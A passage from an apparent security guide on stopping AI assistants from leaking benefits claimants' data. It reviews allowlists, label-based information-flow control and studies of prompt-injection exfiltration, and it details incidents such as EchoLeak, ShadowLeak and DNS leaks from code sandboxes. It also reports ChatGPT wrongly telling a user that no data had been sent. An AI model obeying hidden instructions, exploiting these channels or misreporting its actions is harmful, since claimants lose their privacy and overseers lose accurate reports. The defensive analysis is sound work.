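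Many browsers and office programs now include AI features, so the agency also has to control extensions and turn off the features it hasn't approved. If an approved service shares a web address with a consumer chatbot, the agency may need to restrict sign-in to its own accounts. No network rule will prevent a caseworker from photographing the screen with a personal phone. When the gateway blocks a chatbot, the page it shows should link to the approved assistant, because someone with a letter to finish may otherwise try another site.

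### A rule set for the caseworker assistant

The rules below assume that the agency rents its model in an authorised government cloud and has approved one search company for questions that contain no case details.

| From | To | What the rule permits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Model and embedding endpoints | POST to two fixed addresses | The proxy adds the agency's key and removes any other |
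| Case-search tool | Case database | Read-only queries | The caseworker's access rights apply |
| Web-lookup tool | Approved search company | GET | At most 120 characters and three searches per request; no claimant details |
| Web-lookup tool | 15 government sites | GET | Listed pages only; at most two redirects, each rechecked |
| Email tool | Agency mail server | Saving a draft | Only the caseworker can send it |
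| Application | Agency log store | Adding records | The assistant can't read or delete them |
| Assistant's page in the browser | Assistant's own server | Loading text and images | No remote images or link previews |
| Anything else | Anywhere | Nothing | Refuse and record |

Removing other keys matters because an attacker may have an account with the same model provider. If the proxy checked only the host name, an assistant following hidden instructions could send a file to that account.

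The search rule is the weakest. Three searches of 120 characters could hold a claimant's name, address and bank account number, and the detectors that check searches will miss some details. The data would go to the search company, not directly to the attacker, but this would still be an unauthorised disclosure.

### The Silent Egress study

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared network controls with a simpler approach, telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The software fetched the page and put its text into the model's context, which also contained a secret. The page contained instructions for the agent to send the secret to the researchers' server.

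The researchers put the instructions in four different places, including the page's title and its description. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions told it to send the secret either whole or in pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent sent data to the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer alone would have missed them. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

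The split-secret attack is meant to get past filters that check one request at a time. The agent sends the secret in four separate pieces, and the attacker rejoins them. The agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it had to send the whole secret at once. The researchers suggest that the longer instructions were harder to follow.

Lan and colleagues define a completion rate for the split attack, the share of runs in which every piece arrives, but never report it, so it isn't clear how often an attacker would have obtained the whole secret. Their worked example splits a 20-character key into four pieces of four characters each, which leaves out the last four characters. They also report Leak@k, the share of runs in which any sensitive fragment appears in the first *k* requests. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1 by this definition, because the first three requests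 include the first one. But they report a Leak@3 of 15.8% and a Leak@1 of 26.3% for split secrets, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

The researchers then tested defences against the simplest attack, which used a direct link, put the instructions in the body of the page and sent the secret whole. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Leak rate |
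|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| Delimiters around web content | 100% | 1.000 |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0.000 |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0.000 |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0.000 |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0.000 |
| All of these | 0% | 0.000 |

A hardened prompt that told the model never to follow instructions from web content helped somewhat, but the agent still leaked data in 20 of 30 runs. Adding delimiters that marked web content as untrusted reduced this to 17, a difference small enough to be chance.

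The allowlist scored perfectly because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that wasn't on the list, so working software had to block it. The result confirms that the block doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that an agency will choose a safe list. They acknowledge that attackers may use compromised legitimate sites or redirects, but they didn't test the allowlist against either.

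The filter called "redirect detection" blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and web addresses containing words such as "collect", but it doesn't follow redirects. The study's own example of an attack address contains the word "collect". The filter's result of zero is therefore also weak evidence.

The results for the keyword and entropy filters are harder to explain. These filters act only after the model has produced a request, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text when the entropy filter was on, but they don't explain how the model could have known about the filter. The example key also scores only about 3.85 bits, below the filter's threshold of 4.0, so the filter would have let the key through if the tests used a similar one.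 Both filters therefore need retesting, preferably with split secrets included, which the researchers didn't try against any of the defences.

The researchers describe their setup as favourable to the attacker because the secret was already in the context, the standard instructions were minimal, and the model was small. But they argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

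### Tests on stronger models

Results since then are mixed, but the best current models resist these attacks much better. Rahman and Kim found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, never leaked the secret in ten kinds of openly worded attack. When they presented the same transfer as a routine technical step, the most effective wordings made it leak the secret 100% of the time. Removing the instruction to keep the secret confidential raised the average leak rate for the reworded attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, so the instruction gave little protection.

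A more detailed instruction that banned sending the secret "in any form" stopped all these leaks, but without those three words the leak rate was 48.8%. An agency can't rely on a defence that is so sensitive to wording. A list of permitted destinations blocked every attack, though again by design. The researchers also tried 48 attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none succeeded, but they couldn't tell which of its protections was responsible.

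*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) similarly found that models didn't reliably obey an explicit list of the tools they were allowed to use. A proxy that hid the other tools and checked each call reduced unauthorised calls to zero.

More recent models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. In browser tests reported in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and never against Claude Opus 4.6. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that attacks through stored memory stole no credentials in tests with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus, but with ten trials each, a true success rate as high as 26% could plausibly produce the same result.

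The security company Gray Swan ran a larger test, which Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. Among other companies' models, the best had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust.

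Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in 18 when Anthropic added software that checks tool results for hidden instructions. These figures mostly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety classifiers redirected 95% of the answered requests to it. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

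Suppose someone sends the benefits agency a hostile letter every working day for a year, or about 250 letters. If each letter has an independent 3.77% chance of working, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%. A better model is well worth having, but a 22% chance is still too high for an agency to leave the system's network access unrestricted.

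### Controls in current products

Companies that make programming agents publish the most detail about their network controls. A benefits agency can borrow their designs, but most of the ready-made lists are for software developers.

| Product | Network access | Documented gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | Off by default; once on, it starts with no permitted domains | Doesn't cover the web-fetch tool or MCP servers |
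| Codex cloud | No internet for the agent by default | Set-up scripts have full internet access |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on by default, with a recommended list | Doesn't cover MCP servers or set-up steps |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Optional; cached web pages only | May leave apps connected; doesn't affect Codex |

MCP servers are programs that connect a model to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Claude Code and Copilot leave them outside the restricted area, but a connector to an email system or document store may be the easiest way for data to get out. An agency should therefore isolate the whole application and its connectors, not only the commands the model runs. Anthropic recommends a container or virtual machine for this. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass its firewall.

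### Maintaining the list, or removing web access

Administrators, teams or individual users may decide what goes on the allowlist. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced controls that let administrators set one list for an organisation and prevent individual teams from adding to it. By default, each team still makes these decisions. Unless an administrator has locked the list, a Claude Code user who chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" permits a site in future sessions too, so the list can grow without anyone reviewing it.

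Ready-made lists of allowed sites save work but reflect the supplier's priorities. OpenAI's list for programmers has about 70 domains, including google.com, github.com and azure.com, and OpenAI updates it. An agency that adopts the list lets OpenAI change where the agency's data can go. For the caseworker assistant, one official should be responsible for the list and record a reason and a review date for each site. The security team should approve additions, because the people who want a new site may not know who can publish or receive data there.

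Strict lists also block useful work. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take some trial and error, and that frequent warnings can train people to click through them. If caseworkers make 600 web lookups a day and 3% need an unlisted site, the proxy will refuse 18 a day. It should record these for the list's owner rather than ask the caseworker for permission, since the caseworker usually can't tell whether hidden instructions prompted the request.

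Some research can't be limited to a list of approved sites. A fraud investigator, for example, may need to look at the website of any employer in the country. The agency can provide a separate assistant for this, with web access but no connection to case files. The investigator can still type a claimant's name into it, but a hostile web page can't make the assistant retrieve the claimant's file.

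Removing live web access is probably the better choice for the assistant that reads case files. The agency can copy the 15 government sites every night and let the assistant search the copies. Benefit rates rarely change without notice, so a day-old copy will usually be good enough. The agency then no longer needs the two web-lookup rules, including the weak one for searches.

OpenAI made a similar choice in ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode. Browsing uses only cached pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The mode also disables deep research and agent mode. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* cautions that hidden instructions in a cached page or uploaded file can still affect an answer, and that data may still leave through connected apps. In organisation-managed workspaces, administrators have to choose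 which apps remain available. A benefits agency using this mode would need to disable any app that could write claimants' details somewhere an outsider might read them.

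## Tracking sensitive data through the system with labels

An allowlist controls only where a request goes. If the search company is on the list, the caseworker assistant can still send it a claimant's name. Information-flow control, one way to implement NIST's control AC-4, allows or blocks a request based on the data involved as well as the destination. Software labels each piece of data by sensitivity and origin, tracks the labels as the assistant works, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go.

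### From classified files to language models

The idea comes from military computing. In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a mathematical model of the US Defense Department's rules for classified information. Under these rules, users can't read files above their own level or write to files below it. The ban on writing to lower levels can't prevent someone with a Secret clearance from telling a friend what they have read. But it also applies to the programs that person runs, any of which could copy secret text into an unclassified file without the person noticing. A language model that has read a case file poses much the same problem.

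In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to stop unreliable sources from corrupting reliable records. Systems for language models usually combine both ideas. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. The integrity label matters for leaks because an outsider's text may contain a prompt injection.

When software combines data, the result gets the least strict label that is at least as strict as the label of every input. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, this is written *L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*) ⊔ *L*(*y*). It is hard to tell which parts of the context a model used, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. A summary of a claimant's file that mentions only that she turned forty in March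 therefore has the same label as the file, although a DLP tool might find nothing sensitive in it.

The system may send data labelled *L* to destination *D* only if *D* is cleared for *L*. In symbols, this is *L* ⊑ *C*(*D*), where *C*(*D*) is the clearance of *D* and ⊑ means "is no stricter than".

A label can also be a list of permitted readers. Suppose the label on a tenancy record lists caseworkers, fraud investigators and the model provider, and the label on a medical report lists caseworkers, medical assessors and the model provider. Only caseworkers and the model provider are on both lists, so only they may read a summary of the two documents.

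### A web lookup that the software refuses

Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant whether an applicant qualifies for a housing supplement. The assistant reads the applicant's email and case file, then tries to search the web. The agency treats this email as public because it contains only a general question about the rules, though such emails are normally confidential.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the whole context |
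|---|---|---|
| The caseworker asks the question | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The assistant reads the email | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The assistant reads the case file | Trusted, confidential | Untrusted, confidential |
| The model requests a web search | Untrusted, confidential | No change, because the software refuses the call |

The search company is cleared only for public data, so the software blocks the call. That decision doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or the words in the query, so hidden instructions in the email can't change it. The software would also block a harmless search for the current benefit rate, because a model that has read the file could put something from it into any query. The assistant could have made that search before it opened the file, when everything in its context was public.

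*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies for deciding whether to allow a tool call. "Trusted action" allows a call if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. "Permitted flow" allows a call if every recipient may read the data. For tools that send data out, the paper's system accepts a call that passes either test, which lets users deliberately share a confidential file with someone new.

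That is too lenient for a benefits agency. If the assistant had read the case file but not the email, its context would have been trusted and confidential, and a search containing the applicant's details would have passed the trusted-action test. The agency has no right to disclose those details, no matter who decided to run the search. It should therefore require permitted flow for every call, and also require trusted action for calls that send email or change a record.

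Costa and colleagues normally check labels only before tool calls, because they assume that attackers can't observe requests to the model. An agency that rents its model should check those requests too, since the model endpoint is one of the destinations in its table.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work and never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but can't call tools.

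*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to email the landlord named in a claimant's letter, quote the case number and request a copy of the tenancy agreement. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the letter, has the quarantined model extract the landlord's address, gets the case number from the database and sends the email.

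An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Hidden instructions in the letter can't add a step that sends the claimant's bank details, because the program is already written. But they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the landlord's. So before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. The attacker isn't a permitted reader of the case number, so the function blocks the call. It would also block an email to the real landlord unless the agency had listed landlords as permitted readers.

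Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The attacker's instructions are in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Later tests produced lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, though it didn't stop every attack. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, CaMeL completed 49 tasks.

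These differences probably come more from the models and the adaptations than from CaMeL's rules. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 tasks failed because the model wrote a program that didn't do what the user wanted. An agency would need to measure the completion rate on its own tasks.

CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that developers have to document the format of each tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes code to process those results before receiving any. This is a modest, one-time job, but the run-time overhead is harder to avoid. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that the system has to write a program, often correct it after errors, and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

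*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40 for 17 computer-use tasks, each attempted five times. If that total covers every attempt, each cost about 6 cents. At that price, the caseworker assistant's 4,000 daily requests would cost about $250, compared with the $100 estimated earlier at list prices. Most of its requests are simpler than operating a computer, so the real difference may be smaller.

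### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to let the model choose one step at a time. The software keeps a label for the current context. If a tool returns data with a stricter label, the software stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading its contents, for example to forward a claimant's letter to the appeals team.

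If the task requires a summary of the letter, a quarantined model reads the variable and writes the summary to a new variable. The main model can open a variable itself, but its context then takes on the stricter label and the software may refuse later calls. If the provider also runs the quarantined model, it still receives the hidden data. An agency could avoid this by running that model on its own hardware.

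In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and found no real breaches. With the label checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding untrusted data didn't stop every attack by itself.

The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

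| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so the software correctly refused them under its rules. Benefits work includes many similar tasks. For example, a claimant may write to ask the agency to pay a new bank account, and the software can't distinguish this genuine request from an attack. A caseworker should decide whether to approve that change anyway. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

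The perfect security result depends on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could come from a field that the system trusted. The tests show that the checks work when the labels are right, but an agency can't know in advance which fields future attacks will use.

### Systems from 2026

FIDES doesn't give the model the rules that the software enforces, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and lose access to tools it needs. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the model information about the labels and policies. It also instructs the model to explain why it needs to open a variable and to list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

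With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, the average number of approvals across all completed tasks fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2 with PRUDENTIA, though the completion rate fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. o3-mini and o4-mini are now old, and current models would probably complete more tasks under the same rules.

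CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring a supervisor to approve a disclosure before the assistant sends the email. If some path through the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the model a description of that path so it can write a new program. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies this way. It leaves most rules about who may read data to CaMeL's own checks, because the list of readers may not be known until the program runs. Its benefit for leak prevention is therefore mainly that it avoids wasted work.

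*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds labels into a programming language, so a model that has read untrusted text can still make any tool call that the labels permit. This is more flexible than Willison's design, in which such a model can't use any tools.

### When labels spread too far

Label creep is older than Bell and LaPadula's model. Under a scheme from 1969, a file took on the highest classification level among the files its user had open. If someone writing a Secret report looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became Secret. Over time, everything in the system moved towards the top level.

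The same happens in a long conversation with an assistant. If caseworkers make 600 web lookups a day and 500 of them come after the assistant has opened a case file, the software will block those 500, or two or three per caseworker, and people will soon stop using it.

The agency can start a new context for each case, which it should do anyway. It can also run web lookups in a separate context that contains only a general question chosen from a form, so no case data can reach the search company. Variables also help, but systems based on them can be slow, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Researchers also still need good rules for deciding when it is safe to relax a label, according to the same survey.

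*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software that tracks which individual records an agent has read. When the agent tries to send something, a checker receives the outgoing text and all those records, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references. But a checker that uses a language model can make mistakes, so the agency should use it in addition to the fixed rule.

### Old records and ignored labels

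The benefits agency's 480,000 field values have no labels, and there are too many to label one at a time. But the files have only 40 kinds of field, so officials can set a confidentiality label for each kind and add a stricter one for values that came from the IRS or FBI. Free-text notes should have the strictest label that applies to anything they might contain. The agency can treat old shared folders as confidential and untrusted until someone reviews them.

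Integrity labels are easier to get wrong, because a case database seems trustworthy but may contain text that claimants typed into an online form. The agency could treat a value as trusted only if staff chose it from a fixed list or its own software calculated it. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might also upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt-injection detector checks it, but they warn against relying too much on such detectors. If an attacker's text got past the detector, it would be labeled trusted.

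Even correct labels don't protect data if the software doesn't check them. In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that the chat feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarising emails that users had marked as confidential. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that this happened even when customers had set up DLP policies. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, and that Microsoft has deployed a fix.

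Microsoft's notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, where it attributed the fault to a "code issue", according to TahawulTech. The NHS said patient information had not been exposed and the contents of the emails stayed with the people who wrote them. But Copilot had still processed messages that customers had told it not to.

An agency that tests only the inbox could easily miss a fault like this. It should put a labelled test message in every folder and data store that the assistant can search, ask the assistant about each message, and repeat the test after updates.

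### Decisions that reveal data indirectly

An assistant can disclose a fact without copying any of the data. Suppose it opens the appeals page of a public website only when the agency has refused a claim. Anyone who can see the website's logs and knows whose claim the assistant was working on can infer the refusal.

The strictest standard is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires everything an uncleared observer can see to be the same no matter what the confidential data contains. Costa and colleagues considered this too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential. FIDES instead enforces explicit secrecy, which covers the direct movement of data but not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

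CaMeL does track some of these indirect flows. For example, it blocks an email that a program sends only when a claimant's bank balance is above a threshold. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps. CaMeL raises a value's label only when the program changes that value, but skipping a change can also reveal information. CaMeL also runs inside a retry loop that doesn't track labels. Each refusal can reveal one bit, so an attacker who could trigger repeated attempts and observe the results could learn a nine-digit Social Security number in about 30 attempts.

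Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language that tracks labels through every operation. They used the proof-checking program Lean to prove that it satisfies a version of noninterference that still allows confidential data to affect whether a program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running.

An agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's completion rate. The result is promising, but it covers only one of AgentDojo's four settings, and the proof can't correct a wrong label or a badly written policy.

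### Releasing data through fixed formats

A benefits agency has to send out some confidential data, for example when it writes to a landlord, so it needs a way to relax labels in particular cases. One way is to let a quarantined model return only yes or no, or one item from a list.

FIDES records an answer's format as part of its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from 50 reason codes carries at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. An answer that short can't contain a web address or a set of instructions, so a policy may allow the main model to act on it even if it came from an untrusted letter.

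The limit applies to each answer, so the agency also has to limit how many answers the system releases. Even one short answer, such as whether a claimant has HIV, can be very sensitive. The format also doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because a hostile letter can still make the system answer yes when the correct answer is no.

Costa and colleagues left these restricted formats out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't measure how well the formats work. Garby and colleagues point out that it can be impossible to tell from a particular run of FIDES whether a value was released intentionally or leaked. LLMbda requires programmers to mark each place where the program relaxes a label, so a reviewer at least has a list to check.

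### Asking a person to approve a transfer

Human approval is more flexible than a fixed format. PRUDENTIA lets a user either approve a single tool call or endorse a document, which changes the document's label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, endorsing it takes one decision instead of ten. But if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, all later steps treat that instruction as trusted.

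Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out an equivalent button for making confidential data public. They argued that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each transfer separately. Separate approval also suits a benefits agency, because a landlord may need a claimant's case number but has no right to her medical history.

It is less clear how well people judge these requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals each system needed in AgentDojo and assumed that a person would decide correctly every time, so their figures don't measure the quality of the decisions. They warn that frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking.

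Much of the evidence for that warning seems to come from other kinds of automation and security warnings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says substantial research has found that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, screen design, familiarity and time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites complacency measurements by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, and argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than checking a sample of actions within strict limits. But it says greater autonomy is justified when an action is reversible. An agency can't reverse the release of a claimant's file, and a sample check would find the leak only afterwards.

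The agency should reserve caseworker approval for the few transfers that its rules permit but its software can't judge. A caseworker's approval doesn't make an unlawful transfer lawful, so the software should block any transfer of IRS data to a search company and give the caseworker no option to approve it. For the remaining requests, the label-tracking software should show the data's label, source and recipient on the approval screen.

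*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends testing them with proposals that contain a material error but have no effect if approved. Suppose the agency mixes 100 of these test proposals into a month's work and caseworkers reject 70. If each decision is independent, an attacker who can trigger three proposals has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one approved.

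## Attack paths that remain after filtering

Researchers have extracted data from commercial AI products that already had several of the controls described so far. Some leaks went through permitted services or the provider's own connections, and others used network traffic that nobody had thought to filter. An agency can learn more from which control each attack defeated than from which product was attacked. The companies have fixed the faults described here, but similar ones will probably turn up elsewhere.

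### Permitted services that pass data on

An allowlist limits which services the assistant can contact, but not which servers those services contact. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything, depended on a permitted service that would fetch any URL it received. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

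*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential text. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker despite three defences that should have prevented it.

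| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classifier that looked for prompt injection in incoming text | The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient |
| Filter that removed outside links from answers | It didn't recognise an alternative way of writing a link |
| Content security policy that blocked images from unknown domains | The policy permitted a Microsoft Teams preview service, which fetched the attacker's address itself |

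If the content security policy had worked, the employee would have had to click a link for the data to leave. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

A relay like the Teams service is harder to control than a redirect. The agency's proxy can check a redirect before the program follows it, but a relay makes the second request from its own server, so the proxy can check only the connection to the permitted Microsoft domain.

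Microsoft scored the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, although "real-world" here means only that the product was real. Rehberger had already shown a leak from Copilot a year earlier, but that attack required the user to click.

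According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips that style of link, and embedded images, from outside content. This blocks the format the attack used, but an attacker may find another that the filter doesn't recognise. They also recommend marking outside text with tags and instructing the model not to follow commands inside the tags. Lan and colleagues found that similar markers alone made no difference, at least with a small model. The more useful recommendation is to keep outside emails out of any context that contains internal files.

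The caseworker assistant's rules would have stopped this attack, because the page loads images only from the assistant's own server and removes remote ones. The agency still needs to make sure that this server has no preview function that fetches other addresses. The 15 government sites could also contain relays. If each has a 5% chance of offering one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, about 54%. The proxy would block a request that carried an attacker's address to a relay, because it permits only listed pages on those sites. A rule that permitted whole domains would let the request through.

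### Connections from the provider's network

An agency's proxy can't check a request that starts on the provider's servers. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which carries out long research tasks on its own. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the attack began with instructions hidden in an email and worked when the user had given the agent access to Gmail.

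The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data out from there, so the attack left no visible sign on the user's network or devices. Even a perfect proxy on an agency's network could have missed it. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI confirmed on 3 September that it had resolved it.

The same blind spot exists for any tool a provider runs, such as a built-in web search, a code sandbox or an email connector. Developers can often turn these on with a single setting in the request to the model. If someone turned on web search for the caseworker assistant, the searches would leave from the provider's network, so the agency's limits on length, number and content wouldn't apply.

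The agency's proxy already decrypts requests to the model endpoint, so it can block any request that turns on a provider-run tool. The agency then runs all the tools itself and can see each connection. This is less convenient, and it doesn't work for products such as Deep Research, where the provider's tools are the main feature. An agency that wants to use such a product for case files has to rely on the provider's controls and whatever records the provider keeps of outgoing requests.

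### Name lookups from code sandboxes

Many assistants can run code that the model writes, for example to add up a claimant's payments from a spreadsheet. The provider usually runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have little or no network access. In March 2026, two security companies disclosed that sandboxes from Amazon and OpenAI blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups, which can carry data to an attacker's name server.

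BeyondTrust (2026) tested the code interpreter in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building agents. Amazon Web Services had advertised the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as providing complete isolation with no external access, but the researchers used DNS lookups to send commands into the sandbox and get the results back. They could also read any files in Amazon's S3 storage service that the sandbox had permission to open.

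AWS had left DNS lookups on because the sandbox needed them to reach S3. In the researchers' first test, the connection appeared to fail from inside the sandbox, but the lookup still reached their server. An administrator who tried to open a website from the sandbox would have seen an error and concluded that the isolation worked. A proper test has to check whether the lookup reaches a name server the tester controls.

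Name lookups carry data more slowly than ordinary uploads, but still fast enough to matter. Suppose a case file has 40 fields of 50 characters each, at eight bits per character, or 16,000 bits in total. The researchers' method put up to 60 characters of encoded data, or 360 bits, in each lookup, so a complete file would need 45 lookups. At ten lookups a second, sending all 12,000 files would take about 15 hours.

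An attacker first has to get code to run in the sandbox. Hidden instructions in a spreadsheet could do this, as could a compromised version of one of the interpreter's more than 270 third-party packages. The damage depends on the sandbox's access rights. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account, although a sandbox that adds up payments needs access to one folder at most.

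AWS deployed a fix in November 2025, withdrew it, and decided in December to change its documentation instead. It said the service was operating as expected, although it gave the problem a severity score of 7.5. It recommended another network mode, where the customer controls name lookups. A month after the researchers disclosed the problem publicly, AWS blocked the attack in Sandbox mode as well. An agency that had relied on the original promise of complete isolation would have had to notice the changed documentation to learn that the promise was wrong.

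Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports an equivalent fault in ChatGPT that bypassed both the network block and an approval step. Normally, when a custom version of ChatGPT (a GPT) sends data to an outside service, the user sees the data and its destination and can refuse. The model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so the DNS lookups triggered no approval request.

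The researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor, and a test user uploaded laboratory results to it. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. The attack didn't need to send the whole document, because the name and the assessment were the most valuable parts. A filter that looks for large transfers could easily miss one that small.

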